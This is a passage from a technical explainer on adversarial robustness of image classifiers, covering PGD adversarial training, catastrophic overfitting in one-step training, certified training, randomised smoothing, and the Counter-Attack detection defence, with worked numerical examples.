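Most of the leaderboard's models come from adversarial training, which looks for weights θ that make the highest loss in each neighbourhood small on average:

minimise over θ: the average over samples of max L(θ, x′, y), for x′ in N(x)

The inner maximum is an optimal attack. In practice, each training step runs a heuristic attack such as PGD on a batch of samples, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the points the attack found.

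Changing the weights to reduce the loss at the worst point may not lower the maximum loss, because the worst point can move when the weights change. Danskin's theorem (1967) shows that if the loss is smooth in the weights and the worst point is unique, then for a very small step the maximum changes at the same rate as the loss at that point. The training program can therefore hold the point fixed and use the gradient there to update the weights.

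Mądry and colleagues concluded that the gradient at any point with the highest loss gives a direction that lowers the maximum loss. This can fail when two points tie for the highest loss. Suppose the weights a and b are both 0, and the loss is 1 + a + b at one point and 1 − 2a + b at another, so both losses are 1. A gradient step computed at the first point lowers both weights by 0.1, which reduces the first loss to 0.8 but raises the second to 1.1. Lowering b alone by 0.1 would have reduced both to 0.9. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same problem and a remedy from 2023, which combines the gradients from several adversarial examples.

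Training on a point that isn't the worst in the neighbourhood doesn't guarantee any improvement at the worst point. In the earlier one-input example, with a margin of 1 + 0.5d − 4 × ReLU(d − 0.5), PGD ends at d = −1, where the margin is 0.5, and misses the error at d = 1, where the margin is −0.5. To raise the margin at d = −1, a training step might increase the constant from 1 to 1.1 and reduce the slope from 0.5 to 0.4. The margin at d = −1 then rises to 0.7, but the margin at d = 1 stays at −0.5.

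*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to training with PGD, but says this training seems to work well in practice. Training with weaker attacks can fail completely.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Seven-step PGD makes training several times slower, so researchers have often tried the one-step sign attack instead. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and tested them at 8/255 with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts:

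| Attack used in training | Ordinary accuracy | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the sample | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| Same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 min |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
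| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

In the failed runs, the network became fairly robust and then suddenly lost all robustness to PGD, which Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such collapse, in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had learned to make the one-step search used in training fail, but adversarial examples still existed and PGD found them.

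Training with a weak search, such as a one-step attack, can still produce real robustness, but accuracy under that same search can't show whether it has. Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with one-step attacks from random starts, and an exact solver proved it robust on 96.8% of test images at an epsilon of 0.1, compared with 96.7% for a network trained on PGD.

The variety of the training examples does not explain why random starts help, although Wong and colleagues thought it did. A one-step attack that starts from the sample moves every pixel by the full epsilon, so it reaches only the corners of the neighbourhood. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether this lack of variety matters by training on PGD attacks whose results they had pushed out to the corners. Accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

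They argue instead that a random start makes the total change shorter. The one-step attack relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which is more accurate for a shorter change. When they also used early stopping, a plain step of 7/255 worked about as well without a random start as with one. During a collapse, the gradients at nearby points are no longer aligned, and a single step fails under that condition. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a training penalty that keeps these gradients aligned.

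Random starts prevent one-step training from collapsing only at smaller values of epsilon. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, they worked up to an epsilon of 9/255 and failed at 10/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that at 12/255, one-step training had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack with or without random starts, while two newer variants kept 30% and 32%. When the better variant was trained and tested at 8/255, its accuracy was 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, so a network that hasn't collapsed can still look about nine points more robust under PGD than under a stronger attack.

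Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined why training doesn't recover after a collapse. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data. Pan then measured networks along the straight line between the collapsed weights and a running average of the weights, which was still robust. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the line, while accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. The training loss therefore has almost no slope leading back to the robust weights.

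Pan fixes this by returning to the averaged weights whenever accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD drops more than eight points below its best. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's own one-step method collapsed without this rule, but none of the four runs with it did. Those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training with multi-step attacks and averaged weights gave 50.49%, but multi-step training took about twice as long.

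Pan calculates that, with only four runs, the results are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The rule also relies on ten-step PGD to detect a collapse. One run lost its robustness on the test set while its accuracy under that attack stayed high on the held-out images, so the stronger search failed to detect the collapse too.

### Training on a bound instead

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the highest loss in the neighbourhood, instead of the loss at a point found by an attack. Suppose interval arithmetic shows that the correct class scores between 1 and 3 anywhere in the neighbourhood, and that the only other class scores between 0 and 2. The margin is then at least 1 − 2 = −1, so the cross-entropy is at most 1.31. If an attack finds a point with scores of 2 and 1, the loss there is 0.31, and the true maximum is somewhere between 0.31 and 1.31. Adversarial training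 lowers the loss at the attack's point, which may leave the maximum unchanged, while certified training lowers the bound that the maximum can never exceed.

A loose bound still covers every real error, but training on it also penalises errors that don't exist. Even so, networks trained with the loose bounds of interval arithmetic usually do better than those trained with tighter relaxations. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to tighter bounds making the loss harder to minimise.

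The newest methods combine both kinds of loss. Melis and colleagues train the student on interval bounds and on points found by PGD, where it must match the probabilities the teacher gives the original image. This combined loss is no longer an upper bound on the maximum. The certificates are still valid because they come from a verifier that runs after training.

At 8/255, the student's ordinary accuracy was 19.86 points below the teacher's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 5.30 points lower. At 2/255, the gaps were 9.46 and 4.02 points. The teacher is itself less accurate than an ordinary network would be. Bunzel found that 96 adversarially trained models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255 were on average 7.59 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. More data and computation can shrink this gap. The leaderboard's top entry, a very large network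 trained with 300 million synthetic images, is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network RobustBench lists for comparison.

Certified training has improved more at small epsilons than at large ones. At 2/255, training on interval bounds alone gives 55.99% certified accuracy, and the student network reaches 65.08%. At 8/255, they reach 35.28% and 35.84%. SortNet, a specialised architecture with a limited Lipschitz constant, reaches 40.39% at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods with the same search budget and also found only modest differences at 8/255. The oldest method was still among the best for some trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy.

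They also warn that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, the results were always worse. Each certificate is still valid for its own image, but a verifier could probably certify a smaller share of new images than the published figures suggest.

### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing avoids the search by changing the classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that no change with an L2 length below the following radius can alter the winning label:

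radius = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability, above one half, that the network gives a noisy copy of the input the winning label. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

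The proof works for any network because it identifies the worst one. If the attacker moves the input, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all classifiers that start with a share p of the votes, a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the move loses votes fastest. It keeps its majority until the input has moved by σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p), so every other classifier that starts with the same share keeps its majority at least that far.

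The program can't compute p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95 when σ is 0.25. A million copies with the same label would raise the radius only to 1.09. Each certificate therefore takes many runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong.

The method suits L2 much better than L-infinity. On CIFAR-10, the corners of an L-infinity neighbourhood of 8/255 are at an L2 distance of about 1.74 from its centre. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, σ would have to be about 0.46 to cover those corners. That is nearly half the range from black to white, and few networks can label such noisy images reliably.

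### Running an attack on every input

Marro and Lombardi propose a defence called Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on each input as it arrives. If the attack finds a point within epsilon that the network labels differently, the defence flags the input and passes it to a person or to a slower, more robust model. Otherwise it returns the network's label.

If Counter-Attack uses an exact attack, it flags every input that has been changed by up to epsilon to get a different label. Suppose a classifier labels numbers below 0.5 "low" and numbers above it "high", and epsilon is 0.1. An attacker moves a sample from 0.42 to 0.52 to get the label "high". The original sample is within 0.1 of the altered one and has a different label, so an exact attack on 0.52 must succeed, and Counter-Attack flags the input. The same argument works for any classifier, because distance is the same in both directions.

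An attacker can still cause flags despite the guarantee. Moving a sample from 0.35 to 0.45 leaves its label unchanged but puts it close enough to the boundary to be flagged. Counter-Attack also flags unaltered inputs near a boundary. On the leaderboard's top model at 8/255, an attack as strong as AutoAttack would flag at least a fifth of the ordinary test images. The defence is therefore practical only for a network that is already fairly robust.

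An attacker who can make changes larger than epsilon may find a misclassified input far enough from the decision boundary that Counter-Attack doesn't flag it. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether such an input exists is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete, whereas running Counter-Attack only requires solving an NP-hard problem. In the worst case, fooling this defence is therefore harder than running it, whereas training a robust network is usually harder than attacking one. However, they expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool in practice if the attacker's limit is much larger than epsilon.

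Exact attacks are too slow for most networks. A heuristic attack correctly flags an input when it finds a different label within epsilon, but it can miss one, so an input it doesn't flag may still be an adversarial example. By contrast, a verifier that computes lower bounds on the distance to the nearest point with a different label passes only safe inputs, but may flag other safe inputs.

Marro and Lombardi suggest applying their correction for an attack's overestimates to Counter-Attack. For example, if the attack always overestimated the distance by 10%, Counter-Attack would flag everything within 0.11 instead of 0.1. But an attacker chooses which input to submit, and can look for one on which the defender's attack does unusually badly.
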